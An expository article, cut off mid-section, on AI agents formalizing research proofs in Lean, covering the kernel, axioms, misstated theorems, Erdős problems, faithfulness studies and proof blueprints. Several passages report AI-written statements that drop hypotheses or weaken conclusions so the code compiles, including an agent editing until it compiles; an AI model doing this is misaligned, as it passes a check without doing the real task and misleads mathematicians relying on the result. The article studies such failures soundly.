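# Autoformalization of research-level proofs by AI agents

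## What it means to formalize a proof

Formalizing mathematics means writing definitions, theorems and proofs in code precise enough for a computer to check every inference. People have done this for decades, slowly and mostly at the margins of the profession. In autoformalization, an AI system translates ordinary mathematical writing into such code. Since September 2025, AI agents (language models that write code, run it, read the errors and try again) have formalized research-level theorems in weeks.

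Much of the interest in formalization comes from a shortage of people to check proofs. Mathematicians usually haven't checked the published theorems they build on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in which nobody can personally verify every result that new work needs, so mathematicians rely on people they know and journals they trust. AI systems now write proofs faster than referees can read them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts. The Indian Express reported that the number fell to 719 a day later, because a sign error in one manuscript invalidated an argument and a construction that two others used. A computer has checked the main result of 300 of the 719 (about 42%), and people would have to check the rest. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told the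 newspaper that it is wrong to hand researchers a "deluge of unverified proofs" and expect them to check it unpaid.

Long proofs are harder for people to check. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages. According to Anthropic's post on formalizing the theorem, several mathematicians had been checking an earlier version for two months when a question from one of them exposed a gap, which took Wiles a year to repair. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026 is a library of 17 million lines of code, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It came without a conventional paper because a printed version would be far too long for any human to check, Alpöge explained in the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check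 new results*.

### One small theorem, from statement to kernel

Alpöge wrote for Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking proofs. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. Lean is based on the Curry–Howard correspondence, an idea from logic that treats a proposition as a type and a proof of it as a program of that type. Checking a proof then becomes type checking, the same sort of test that stops a programmer from putting a word where a number belongs.

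A very small theorem is enough to show the machinery: the sum of two even numbers is even. On paper the proof takes one sentence. If a = 2j and b = 2k, then a + b = 2(j + k). In Lean it looks like this:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨j + k, by rw [hj, hk, Nat.mul_add]⟩
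```

The opening line defines `IsEven n` as the claim that n is twice some natural number. `Nat` is the type of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), `Prop` is the type of propositions, and `∃ k` means "there is a k".

The text from `theorem` up to `:=` is the formal statement. It takes natural numbers a and b, with hypotheses `ha` and `hb` that a and b are even, and its conclusion is that a + b is even. Everything after `:=` is the proof, which here consists of tactics, commands that change the current goal until nothing remains to prove. Each `obtain` unpacks a hypothesis. The one for `ha` gives a number j and the fact `hj` that a = 2j. The last line gives j + k as the number whose double is a + b. It proves the equation by rewriting a as 2j and b as 2k and then multiplying out with `Nat.mul_add`, a theorem that comes with Lean.

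Lean turns these tactics into a proof term, a single expression in its core language. Tidied up, the term is roughly this, where `h` abbreviates the proof that a + b = 2(j + k):

```lean
Exists.elim ha (fun j hj =>
  Exists.elim hb (fun k hk =>
    Exists.intro (j + k) h))
```

The kernel is the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects a proof, and it checks only the term. It works out what the term proves and compares that with the formal statement. `Exists.intro` needs a number w and a proof that a + b = 2w. Here w is j + k, and `h` proves the matching equation, so the innermost expression proves that such a w exists. The kernel unfolds the definition of `IsEven`, finds that `IsEven (a + b)` is the same claim, and accepts the proof. If the last line used j + k + 1 instead, `h` would not prove the required equation and the check would fail. De Moura's slides, *Lean: Machine-Checked Mathematics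 and Verified Programming*, give a smaller example. To prove that 3 is odd, one supplies a k with 3 = 2k + 1, and Lean accepts 1 and rejects 2.

The term refers to `Nat.mul_add` by name instead of containing its proof, which the kernel has already checked. According to the lecture notes *Introduction to Lean*, this sharing makes a library of 283,000 theorems feasible.

Lean's official language reference explains that a bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks the term that each tactic produces. This matters for AI because the check is the same whether a person or an agent wrote the tactics. An agent's guesses, mistakes and ugly code don't count against the finished proof if the kernel accepts the term. Readers still have to trust the kernel, which its designers keep small for that reason. According to the guide *Type Checking in Lean 4*, its main tasks are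 inferring types, simplifying expressions and deciding whether two expressions are equal by definition. Kernels can have bugs too, so programmers have written several independent ones.

### Axioms, sorry and Mathlib

Every proof ultimately rests on axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three. `propext` makes two propositions equal when each implies the other. `Classical.choice` supplies an element of any type that has one. `Quot.sound` makes equivalent things equal once they are identified, as with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4.

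Lean allows users to add further axioms, false ones included. It also has a placeholder for a missing proof, `sorry`:

```lean
theorem surprising_sum : 2 + 2 = 5 := by
  sorry
```

This compiles with a warning. Placeholders are useful in a long project because they let people state and use a lemma before anyone has proved it, but a theorem that depends on a placeholder is unproved. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists everything the theorem assumes. For the false sum above, the list contains `sorryAx`, which shows that the proof depends on `sorry`. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have proved something, says the list should contain no axioms other than the three usual ones. This check doesn't catch every problem. The lecture notes *VIASM Mini-Course · Hanoi 2026 · Lecture 6* (2026) warn that a theorem can have an extra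 hypothesis that nothing satisfies, in which case the proof is sound but the theorem may be empty.

Few people start from the axioms alone. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, deriving 2 + 2 = 4 from the usual axioms of set theory takes more than 26,000 steps. Mathematicians instead build on Mathlib, the community's shared library of definitions and proved theorems in Lean, which had almost two million lines in 2025. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, told the magazine that Mathlib covers nearly everything an undergraduate learns. It already contains the theorem about even numbers. It also contains formal statements, checked by its maintainers, of famous problems including Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann Hypothesis.

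### Why it took people years

The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to the length of the human one. The Computational Complexity blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) introduces the term. For a simple proof about even numbers, the factor is perhaps five, counting by lines, but for research mathematics it can be much larger. One reader of the post reported factors of around 1,000 for recent formal proofs in complexity theory, where the bookkeeping for Turing machines with several tapes is laborious. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that in November 2026, agents from the company AxiomMath turned about 7,654 pages of algebra and geometry into some 16 million lines of Lean, or roughly 2,100 lines a page.

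A formal proof may include background that the human author only cited, which inflates the ratio. The ratio also depends on who writes the formal proof. Another reader of the same post, discussing a largely AI-written library, thought the use of AI had influenced its size much more than the subject had.

Van Doorn estimates that a person needs days or even weeks to formalize one page of a textbook proof when the library already contains all the concepts it uses, and often it does not. Human proofs skip steps that any expert can fill in, and they cite centuries of published work, while a formal proof has to contain every step and can cite only what somebody has already formalized. Few projects succeeded. In *The rise of formalism in mathematics*, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, singles out several, including the prime number theorem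 and the four colour theorem, both in 2004, and the odd order theorem in 2013. He adds that the mathematics community barely reacted.

Two of the human projects did attract attention. One was the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no packing of equal balls in three-dimensional space is denser than the face-centred cubic packing, the way grocers stack oranges in a pyramid. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, with hundreds of pages of argument and extensive computer calculation. After years of review, the referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify the whole proof. Hales (2024) writes in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that these delays prompted the project to check the proof by computer, which a large collaboration finished in 2014. By Hales's own figures, reported in the Indian Express, the project took about 20 work-years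 and around 500,000 lines of proof scripts in proof assistants older than Lean.

Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, had a different reason. He wanted to convince himself that his own proof was correct. Its parts depended on each other in such a complicated way that he was unsure of it even after finishing, and Quanta Magazine (2021) quotes him doubting that he could rebuild it in his head. Hardly anyone else knew the field well enough to referee it. He wrote the proof down in November 2019 and a year later asked Buzzard whether the Lean community could formalize it in Lean. After about half a year, according to Spektrum, the volunteers had confirmed the argument he was worried about.

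In both cases the proof had a human author who understood most of it and took part in the check, or at least started it. This may not be true of a proof written by an AI system.

### Three separate questions

A reader can ask three questions about a formalized proof: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the proof is valid, and whether anyone understands it. Checking the proof in Lean answers only the second. The Topos Institute (2026) made nearly the same distinctions in its list of challenges for large-scale autoformalization, which covers whether the formalization is "the same" as the original, whether the proof really proves it, and how to turn formal mathematics back into prose.

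A person also has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. If the definition of `IsEven` mistakenly read `∃ k, n = k`, every number would be even. The theorem would still be true and the kernel would accept a proof of it, but it would be worthless. The correct definition above has a milder limitation, since it covers only natural numbers and leaves out −2 and −4. To notice either problem, a person has to know what "even" should mean. A mismatch matters more when the problem is famous. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post of November 2026, complains that OpenAI advertised progress on a Millennium Prize problem in physics when the theorem it had proved in Lean was of a weaker kind that the official prize description explicitly excludes.

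Checking that a proof is valid is almost entirely automatic. If the code compiles, the kernel accepts it and the proof relies only on accepted axioms, then the theorem as stated follows from those axioms, barring a fault in the checker. Checking the proof with kernels written in different programming languages makes such a fault less likely to go unnoticed, since a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

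The kernel can accept a proof that no one understands. In the example, one could replace the final bracketed reasoning with `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic, and the theorem would pass without the reader learning why it holds. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge has admitted that he does not yet understand every argument in his own proof. A written paper does not always help. The Indian Express mentions a preprint in which researchers argued that the formal proof of OpenAI's claimed result on the Navier–Stokes equations did not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. If they are right, someone could master the paper and still not know why the checked proof works.

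### Four landmark projects

Between September 2025 and November 2026, autoformalization grew from tens of thousands of lines to millions over four projects. Gauss, an agent from Math, Inc. (2026), worked on the strong prime number theorem (a sharper form of the classical result on how primes thin out) and on the packing of spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Poiroux (2025), one of its makers, made the prime number theorem work public in a post in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*. Anthropic's model Claude translated a published proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Riemann Hypothesis had no proof to translate, so the six weeks in the table include finding one.

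The line counts are a poor guide to difficulty. About 2.5 million of the 13 million lines for Fermat are generated boilerplate, according to the log Anthropic (2026) published. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines.

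| Project | Date | Source material | Lines of Lean | Time taken | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem | Announced 11 September 2025 | A known theorem, with human scaffolding and review of key lemmas | About 25,000 | A few weeks | Math, Inc.; Poiroux |
| Sphere packing, dimensions 8 and 24 | February 2026 | An unfinished community project for dimension 8; the original paper for dimension 24 | About 200,000, up from 70,000 before dimension 24 | Two weeks for dimension 24 | Math, Inc. |
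| Fermat's Last Theorem | Begun 7 August 2026, announced in September | Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's proof | 13 million | 11 days | Anthropic; Anthropic |
| Riemann Hypothesis | Released 20 November 2026 | No existing proof; Alpöge and Claude found a new one | 17 million | About six weeks, including the discovery | Lean and Mathlib communities; Techno-Science |

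## Stating the theorem correctly

Lean's kernel checks that a proof term proves a formal statement, but it can't check that the statement matches the theorem the mathematician had in mind. It will therefore accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Mathematicians call a formal statement faithful when it expresses the theorem they intended.

The risk is greater when an AI system writes the statement as well as the proof. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Compilation* that a prover has clearly succeeded if it proves a fixed statement, but a model that writes its own statement can drop a hypothesis or weaken the conclusion and still produce code that compiles. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) prints its agents' instructions, which call wrong or empty statements the number one failure mode of autoformalization. The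 instructions forbid agents to quietly reinterpret a hypothesis, reorder quantifiers until the goal holds trivially, or prove a weaker corollary in place of the real claim. An agent that cannot prove the faithful statement must leave it open, using `sorry` as a placeholder for the missing proof.

### Ways to misstate a theorem

A theorem whose hypotheses can never hold is true whatever its conclusion.

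```lean
theorem almost_fermat (x y z n : Nat) (h₁ : 2 < n) (h₂ : n < 3) :
    x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

The conclusion looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but the two hypotheses require a whole number strictly between 2 and 3. None exists, so the theorem covers no numbers. The tactic `exfalso` changes the goal to deriving a contradiction, and `omega` finds one in the hypotheses.

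The contradiction is usually hidden in a definition. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open conjectures, that Google DeepMind maintains. The collection's definition of a polynomial with odd coefficients once required the i-th coefficient to be odd for every natural number i. Every coefficient above the polynomial's degree is zero, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. The corrected version applies the requirement only up to the degree.

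Lean's conventions also cause trouble. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input of its type, so Mathlib sets 1/0 to 0.

```lean
theorem reciprocal_is_zero : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 :=
  ⟨0, div_zero 1⟩
```

Division by 0 is undefined on paper, but in Lean it gives 0, as the library theorem `div_zero` states. This is harmless when a statement includes the hypothesis that the divisor is not 0, but people leave such hypotheses out because they are assumed on paper. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. The expression `1 / 2 * 2` equals 1 for rational numbers but 0 for natural numbers, where 1/2 rounds down to 0.

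The order of quantifiers matters too. A function f is bounded if a single constant C works for every n, which in Lean is `∃ C, ∀ n, f n ≤ C`. With the quantifiers the other way round, every function qualifies:

```lean
theorem every_function_bounded (f : Nat → Nat) : ∀ n, ∃ C, f n ≤ C :=
  fun n => ⟨f n, Nat.le_refl (f n)⟩
```

Here the constant may depend on n, so f(n) itself works. Two results that sound identical can differ because of the same sort of dependence. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that n points in the plane have at most n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs at distance exactly 1, for some constant C. Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, lists a formal disproof of exactly this claim. It shows that for every C, there are arbitrarily large sets of points with more pairs than the bound allows. According to the package's description, this is weaker than a similarly named problem in a Lean benchmark,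 which requires a fixed gain in the exponent, whereas C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows.

A misplaced bracket can also change the meaning. For Erdős Problem 1054, contributors to Formal Conjectures meant to state that the upper limit of f(n)/n is infinite. The bracket put "is infinite" inside the limit, so the statement took the limit of a sequence of propositions instead of a sequence of numbers.

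Finally, a familiar name can carry an unfamiliar definition:

```lean
def IsPrime (p : Nat) : Prop := p % 2 = 1

theorem twin_primes (N : Nat) :
    ∃ p, N < p ∧ IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime (p + 2) :=
  ⟨2 * N + 1, by omega, by unfold IsPrime; omega, by unfold IsPrime; omega⟩
```

The theorem looks like the twin prime conjecture, the unsolved claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. But `IsPrime` here means "odd", and the proof uses the odd numbers 2N + 1 and 2N + 3. A submission can also change a definition that someone else's statement depends on. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom therefore accept proofs only if they pass a comparator, a tool that checks that every such definition matches a trusted copy.

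Contributors to Formal Conjectures have corrected 291 misstatements, and the project sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Corrected cases |
|---|---|
| The translation misrepresents the text: wrong quantifier or connective, missing hypothesis | 140 |
| The formalizer overlooked how Lean treats a type or operation | 103 |
| The text relies on a convention that it does not spell out | 23 |
| The statement changed as people copied it, usually through typos | 15 |
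| Misplaced brackets and similar slips of syntax | 9 |
| The text itself contains a mathematical error | 1 |

The table counts only errors that someone noticed. In 39 of the 291 cases, the error came from the written mathematics. Repeated attempts to formalize Erdős Problem 978, which asks whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values of a certain kind, showed that the question needed several more hypotheses, so its wording was changed.

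### Open problems solved in the wrong version

Many of the best-documented cases involve Paul Erdős, who posed hundreds of problems, often in more than one version. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects these problems on a website.

In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave the Formal Conjectures statement of Problem 124 to Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system, which found a Lean proof within hours. Nguyễn (2025) asked in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, whether this was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who cares about the Erdős problems should first confirm the statement. Bloom then explained that Erdős had asked two versions, a harder one in a 1996 paper with three co-authors and an easier one in two obscure problem collections in 1997. Aristotle had proved the easier one, and its proof seemed to have no bearing on the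 harder one.

Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result, Brown's criterion, and that nobody noticed until Alexeev ran Aristotle on it. The Lean statement also had an unintended extra hypothesis, but the proof did not use it, so the proof settles a question that Erdős published. Bloom suspected that Erdős had miswritten the problem, though he called this pure speculation.

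Problem 480 is a clearer failure. Harmonic claimed that Aristotle had solved several Erdős problems, but the mathematician Baez reported that its proof for this one was trivial and depended on an error in the formalization.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, an agent that searches for formal proofs, attempted all 353 Erdős statements then in the Formal Conjectures collection and resolved nine. The paper *Formal Conjectures* counts these as nine Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom checked what each proof settled and found that the nine statements belong to seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four. The answer to Problem 741 depends on what "density" means. The agent disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, and a third reading remains open. It settled two of the three parts of Problem 12 and only a variant of Problem 138, so both problems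 are still open.

In each of these cases, someone who knew the problem's history had to judge what the proof had achieved. Myers (2026) made a similar point about 200 AI-written answers to Erdős problems. Graders had found 137 of them fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. He wrote that formalization could help separate the two groups but would do much less to show whether a correct answer had proved anything interesting.

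It helps if people write and review the statement before anyone has a proof. According to *Formal Conjectures*, a Lean proof confirmed the 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture against a statement already in the collection. OpenAI's formalization of its Navier–Stokes result also used the collection's existing statement, with only technical changes. Using an existing statement removes the suspicion that the prover tailored it to the proof, but the statement can still be wrong.

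### How to judge a statement

The first step is to read the definitions. Lean editors can jump from a name to its definition, and a reader should keep following definitions until every name belongs to Mathlib, whose definitions many people have already used. This immediately exposes the false `IsPrime`. Definitions that the project had to write itself deserve the most attention. Reading is less likely to catch odd values that arise several definitions down, as happened with the zeta function.

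The next check is to prove facts that should follow. For `IsPrime`, attempts to prove that 2 is prime and that 9 is not would both fail. For a theorem with several hypotheses, finding an object that satisfies all of them shows that they can hold at once. Formal Conjectures contains 2,144 test statements and 608 basic lemmas about its definitions, which together make up 36.4% of the collection. Such tests catch definitions that are too broad or too narrow, but only in the cases somebody thought to test.

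Another way to catch a misstated theorem is to try to prove its negation. In *FormalMATH*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran automatic provers on the negations of AI-written statements. One statement claimed that a set of numbers was exactly {6, 9, 15}, and a prover refuted it by checking n = 7. AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind prover, attempts proofs and disproofs across Formal Conjectures, and people who inspect the results mostly find misstatements. A failed disproof is only weak evidence that a statement is correct, because a statement that is true but weaker than intended has no disproof. A very short proof of a supposedly hard theorem is a warning sign of that error.

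In back-translation, a person or model translates the Lean code into English and compares the result with the original statement. This works well for finding missing hypotheses and swapped quantifiers. It can miss a name with a misleading definition, since a careless translator who sees `IsPrime` will write "prime". Using two models helps less than one might hope because different models tend to make the same errors, as Zhang and colleagues note.

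A more formal method related to back-translation is to have someone write the statement a second time and prove the two versions equivalent, though both versions can share a misreading. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of statements that their judges had accepted. Lean confirmed that 113 pairs were equivalent, and a limited search found no proof either way for the other 70.

The last step is to ask an expert in the subject. Only an expert is likely to know that a problem has two versions, or that a published source contains a mistake. But experts don't always agree about Lean. Zhang and colleagues had three reviewers judge the same 59 outputs without seeing the automatic verdicts, and each pair agreed on 76% to 91% of cases. In one case, the theorem was about a homomorphism, a map that respects multiplication. The Lean type already guaranteed that property, and the reviewers disagreed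 about whether that was enough to count as stating it.

An expert's approval also lapses when the code changes. *Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026) describes a formalization tool that labels a theorem "verified" after an automatic check and "audited" only after a mathematician has reviewed the statement. The tool removes the "audited" label if anyone edits the source text, the Lean file or any project file it imports.

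### How often AI-written statements are faithful

FormalMATH is a set of 5,560 Lean statements drawn from olympiad and undergraduate problems. Yu and colleagues recorded the share of all candidate statements that survived each stage of its construction. Language models wrote the candidates, and 92.4% compiled. Several general-purpose models then translated these back into English, and the 32.7% that every model judged correct went on to the disproof stage, after which 30.1% remained. Twelve people at the level of International Mathematical Olympiad medallists checked these by hand, over 22 days and at $6.89 a statement, and kept 21.7%.

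Experts rejected more than a quarter of the statements that had passed every automatic check. The 21.7% is not the faithfulness rate, because requiring unanimity also discards good statements. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

Zhang and colleagues took 227 statements from four open textbooks in analysis, complex analysis, topology and algebra, and asked eight AI systems to state them in Lean without proving them. They accepted an output if it compiled and if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each graded its faithfulness at 9 or 10 out of 10. On Aristotle's outputs, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases. It rarely accepted an unfaithful statement but rejected some faithful ones.

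For all eight systems, more statements compiled than the judges accepted, with gaps of 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. The gap was widest for an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages. Of all its statements, 198 (87.2%) compiled and the judges accepted 131 (57.7%). Human reviewers checked all 67 rejections and confirmed 54 as real errors. Lean's feedback produced most of the agent's gain in compiling, but nearly half of that gain consisted of statements that failed the test of meaning, perhaps because an agent that edits code until it compiles can remove part of the theorem.

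The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83% of their statements accepted by GPT-5.2 as the sole judge, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2's own single attempts. A closer review classified only 4 of the two models' 54 rejections as translation errors and attributed most of the rest to mistakes by the judge. The review is weakened by having Claude Opus 5.5 as one of its two reviewers, although Zhang and colleagues first checked it against human labels on 69 other rejections. It also did not cover statements that the judge had wrongly accepted. Even so, the newest models seem to get textbook statements right almost always.

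Research statements are harder to formalize correctly because they often need definitions that Mathlib lacks. An audit of 100 solved problems and supporting statements from Formal Conjectures, all of which had passed human review, found 14 unfaithful ones. Seven differed slightly from the source but were at least as hard, and four were impossible to prove as written. The other three were weaker than intended, so a proof of any of them would have wrongly counted as a success. The project treats 14% as a lower bound on the error rate.

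### The Riemann Hypothesis, clause by clause

Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis is older than Alpöge and Claude's proof. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* gives its text. In the copy below, a comment after two dashes puts each clause into English:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ),                         -- for every complex number s,
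    riemannZeta s = 0 →              -- if the zeta function is zero at s,
    (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →   -- and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on,
    s ≠ 1 →                          -- and s is not 1,
    s.re = 1 / 2                     -- then the real part of s is one half
```

The keyword `def` only gives the proposition a name and does not claim that it is true. The arrows mean "implies".

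**The zeta function.** When the real part of s is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum of 1/nˢ over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Elsewhere the sum diverges, and mathematicians use the only differentiable function on the rest of the complex plane, apart from the point 1, that agrees with it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how Mathlib builds this function in three steps. They start from θ(it), the sum of e^(−πn²t) over all integers n, and define

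- Λ₀(s) = ∫₁^∞ (t^(s/2) + t^((1−s)/2)) · (θ(it) − 1)/2 · dt/t
- Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1−s)
- ζ(s) = π^(s/2) · Λ(s) / Γ(s/2), with a correction at s = 0

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. These formulas don't resemble the sum of 1/nˢ, so a reader cannot recognize the zeta function from them. The evidence that the definition is correct is that the expected properties can be proved from it. According to Mathlib's *Definition of the Riemann zeta function*, the library proves that `riemannZeta` equals the sum whenever the real part of s exceeds 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so these two theorems show that the definition is correct for every s other than 1. Mathlib also proves that ζ(0) = −1/2 and includes Euler's formula ζ(2) = π²/6.

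**The trivial zeros.** Since n starts at 0, −2(n + 1) runs through −2, −4, −6, …. The zeta function is zero at these points because Γ(s/2) becomes infinite there while Λ stays finite. Mathlib contains a proof of this. Riemann knew about these zeros and did not claim that their real part is 1/2. Without the clause, s = −2 would be a counterexample. The statement does not need to exclude 0, because Γ(s/2) and Λ are both infinite there and ζ(0) = −1/2.

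On paper, ζ(1) is undefined because the function grows without limit near 1. Lean still requires a value, and nobody chose this one. The second step of the construction contains 1/(1 − s), which Lean evaluates as 0 at s = 1 because it treats 1/0 as 0. The remaining steps use that 0 to compute ζ(1).

The version that Loeffler first announced had no clause excluding s = 1. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out in an online discussion that if Lean's value for ζ(1) were 0, then 1 would be a zero with real part 1, and anyone could disprove the formal statement using Lean's convention for division by zero. Loeffler and Stoll found, in what they call a lengthy and delicate computation, that the value is ½(γ − log 4π), or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant. Because this is not zero, the statement without the clause was equivalent to the correct one. With the clause `s ≠ 1`, readers don't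 need this computation. Loeffler and Stoll warned in the same paper that an AI system might one day prove or disprove a conjecture through an oversight of this kind, and that mathematicians might believe the result.

`s.re` is a real number, so Lean treats `1 / 2` as real division, which gives one half. With natural numbers, `1 / 2` would equal 0.

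## Dividing a proof into lemmas: the strong prime number theorem

Research proofs are too long to formalize in one go, so large Lean projects usually start from a blueprint, a human-readable plan that divides the proof into small lemmas and records which lemmas depend on which. According to *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026), which describes an AI system that writes its own blueprints, a blueprint contains the necessary definitions, intermediate lemmas of a suitable size, and a final theorem whose proof mostly combines the lemmas. Gauss's first large result, a Lean proof of the strong prime number theorem, relied heavily on such a plan.

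### How to make a blueprint

The Borel–Carathéodory theorem is a good example because its absence held up the strong prime number theorem in Lean. Suppose a function f is holomorphic (differentiable as a function of a complex variable) on the disc |z| ≤ R. Suppose also that f(0) = 0 and that the real part of f never exceeds some positive number M. Then whenever |z| ≤ r < R,

|f(z)| ≤ 2Mr / (R − r).

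An upper limit on the real part therefore limits the size of the whole function. A textbook proof takes a few lines. A blueprint lists every step separately, including those that a textbook leaves to the reader:

1. If the real part of w is at most M, then |w| ≤ |2M − w|, because w is at least as close to 0 as to 2M.
2. The function g = f / (2M − f) is holomorphic on the disc, g(0) = 0 and |g| ≤ 1. (Uses 1.)
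3. |g(z)| ≤ |z| / R. (Uses 2 and the Schwarz lemma.)
4. Since f = 2Mg / (1 + g), the bound on f follows. (Uses 3.)

Each lemma should be small enough to prove without further planning. Lemma 1 passes that test. This is its statement in Lean, with the proof still missing:

```lean
lemma closer_to_zero (w : ℂ) (M : ℝ) (hM : 0 < M) (hw : w.re ≤ M) :
    ‖w‖ ≤ ‖2 * M - w‖ := by
  sorry
```

Here `‖w‖` is Lean's notation for |w|. Somebody else can now start on lemma 2.

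A proof can need many more lemmas than expected. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that one proof of about 62 lines, with no intermediate lemmas, became roughly 84 blueprint entries. Most of the extra entries came from places where the original paper relied on standard facts of probability and analysis. Few came from the number theory, which the paper wrote out carefully.

The next step is to record which results depend on which. Axiom Math's *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes* explains that the company gave every entry a label, a precise statement and a list of the earlier results it uses. The team used the resulting dependency graph to decide in what order to work. In a dependency graph, an arrow runs from A to B if A refers to B, according to *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026).

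The planner also has to mark what Mathlib lacks. The Schwarz lemma is in Mathlib, so lemma 3 takes little work. A missing definition is a bigger obstacle than a missing lemma, because nobody can state the results that mention it.

Blueprints change as the work goes on. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses each lemma its prover fails on as either false as stated or probably true but too hard to prove from the available lemmas. A false lemma needs a new statement, and a hard one usually needs extra lemmas to support it. In the largest run that *LeanMarathon* describes, the agent that repairs blueprints had to step in during 24 of 40 rounds, usually because the agents' own plan had departed from a sound proof and less often because of gaps in the source paper.

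### What the strong theorem adds

The prime number theorem is that the number of primes up to x is approximately x / log x, where log is the natural logarithm. Proofs usually work with a weighted count. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise, and let ψ(x) be the sum of Λ(n) over all n up to x. The theorem is then equivalent to ψ(x) / x tending to 1. The versions differ in how tightly they limit the error, ψ(x) − x:

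| Version | Limit on the size of ψ(x) − x | First Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Less than any fixed fraction of x, once x is large enough | April 2024 |
| Medium | A constant times x · exp(−c(log x)^(1/10)) for some c > 0 | July 2025 |
| Strong | A constant times x · exp(−c(log x)^(1/2)) for some c > 0 | September 2025 |

If both constants were 1, then for x = e¹⁰⁰, a 44-digit number, the error would be at most about 20% of x in the medium version and about 0.005% in the strong version. The strong version's error term is also called the classical one. The best known exponent is 3/5.

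In Lean, the strong theorem can look like this, with ψ already defined:

```lean
theorem strong_pnt : ∃ c : ℝ, 0 < c ∧
    (fun x : ℝ => ψ x - x) =O[atTop]
      (fun x : ℝ => x * Real.exp (-c * (Real.log x) ^ ((1 : ℝ) / 2))) := by
  sorry
```

The symbol `=O[atTop]` means "is at most a constant multiple of, for all large x". Without the annotation `(1 : ℝ)`, Lean would round the exponent down to 0. Since (log x)⁰ = 1, the theorem would then only limit the error to some multiple of x, which is weaker than the plain theorem.

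### How the zeros of zeta control the error

Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, goes through the proof in a set of slides. When the real part of s is greater than 1, writing the zeta function as a product over the primes leads to

−ζ′(s)/ζ(s) = Σ Λ(n)/nˢ.

The quotient ζ′/ζ is the logarithmic derivative of zeta. Perron's formula extracts the terms with n up to x. If one integrates (x/n)ˢ/s along a vertical line to the right of 0, the result is 2πi when n < x and 0 when n > x. It follows that

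ψ(x) = (1/2πi) ∫ (−ζ′(s)/ζ(s)) · xˢ/s ds,

where s runs up a vertical line with real part greater than 1. The integral converges too poorly to justify exchanging it with the sum. Kontorovich's project therefore replaces the sharp cut-off at x with a smooth one, of relative width ε. This changes ψ(x) by at most a constant times εx log x, and the integral then converges absolutely.

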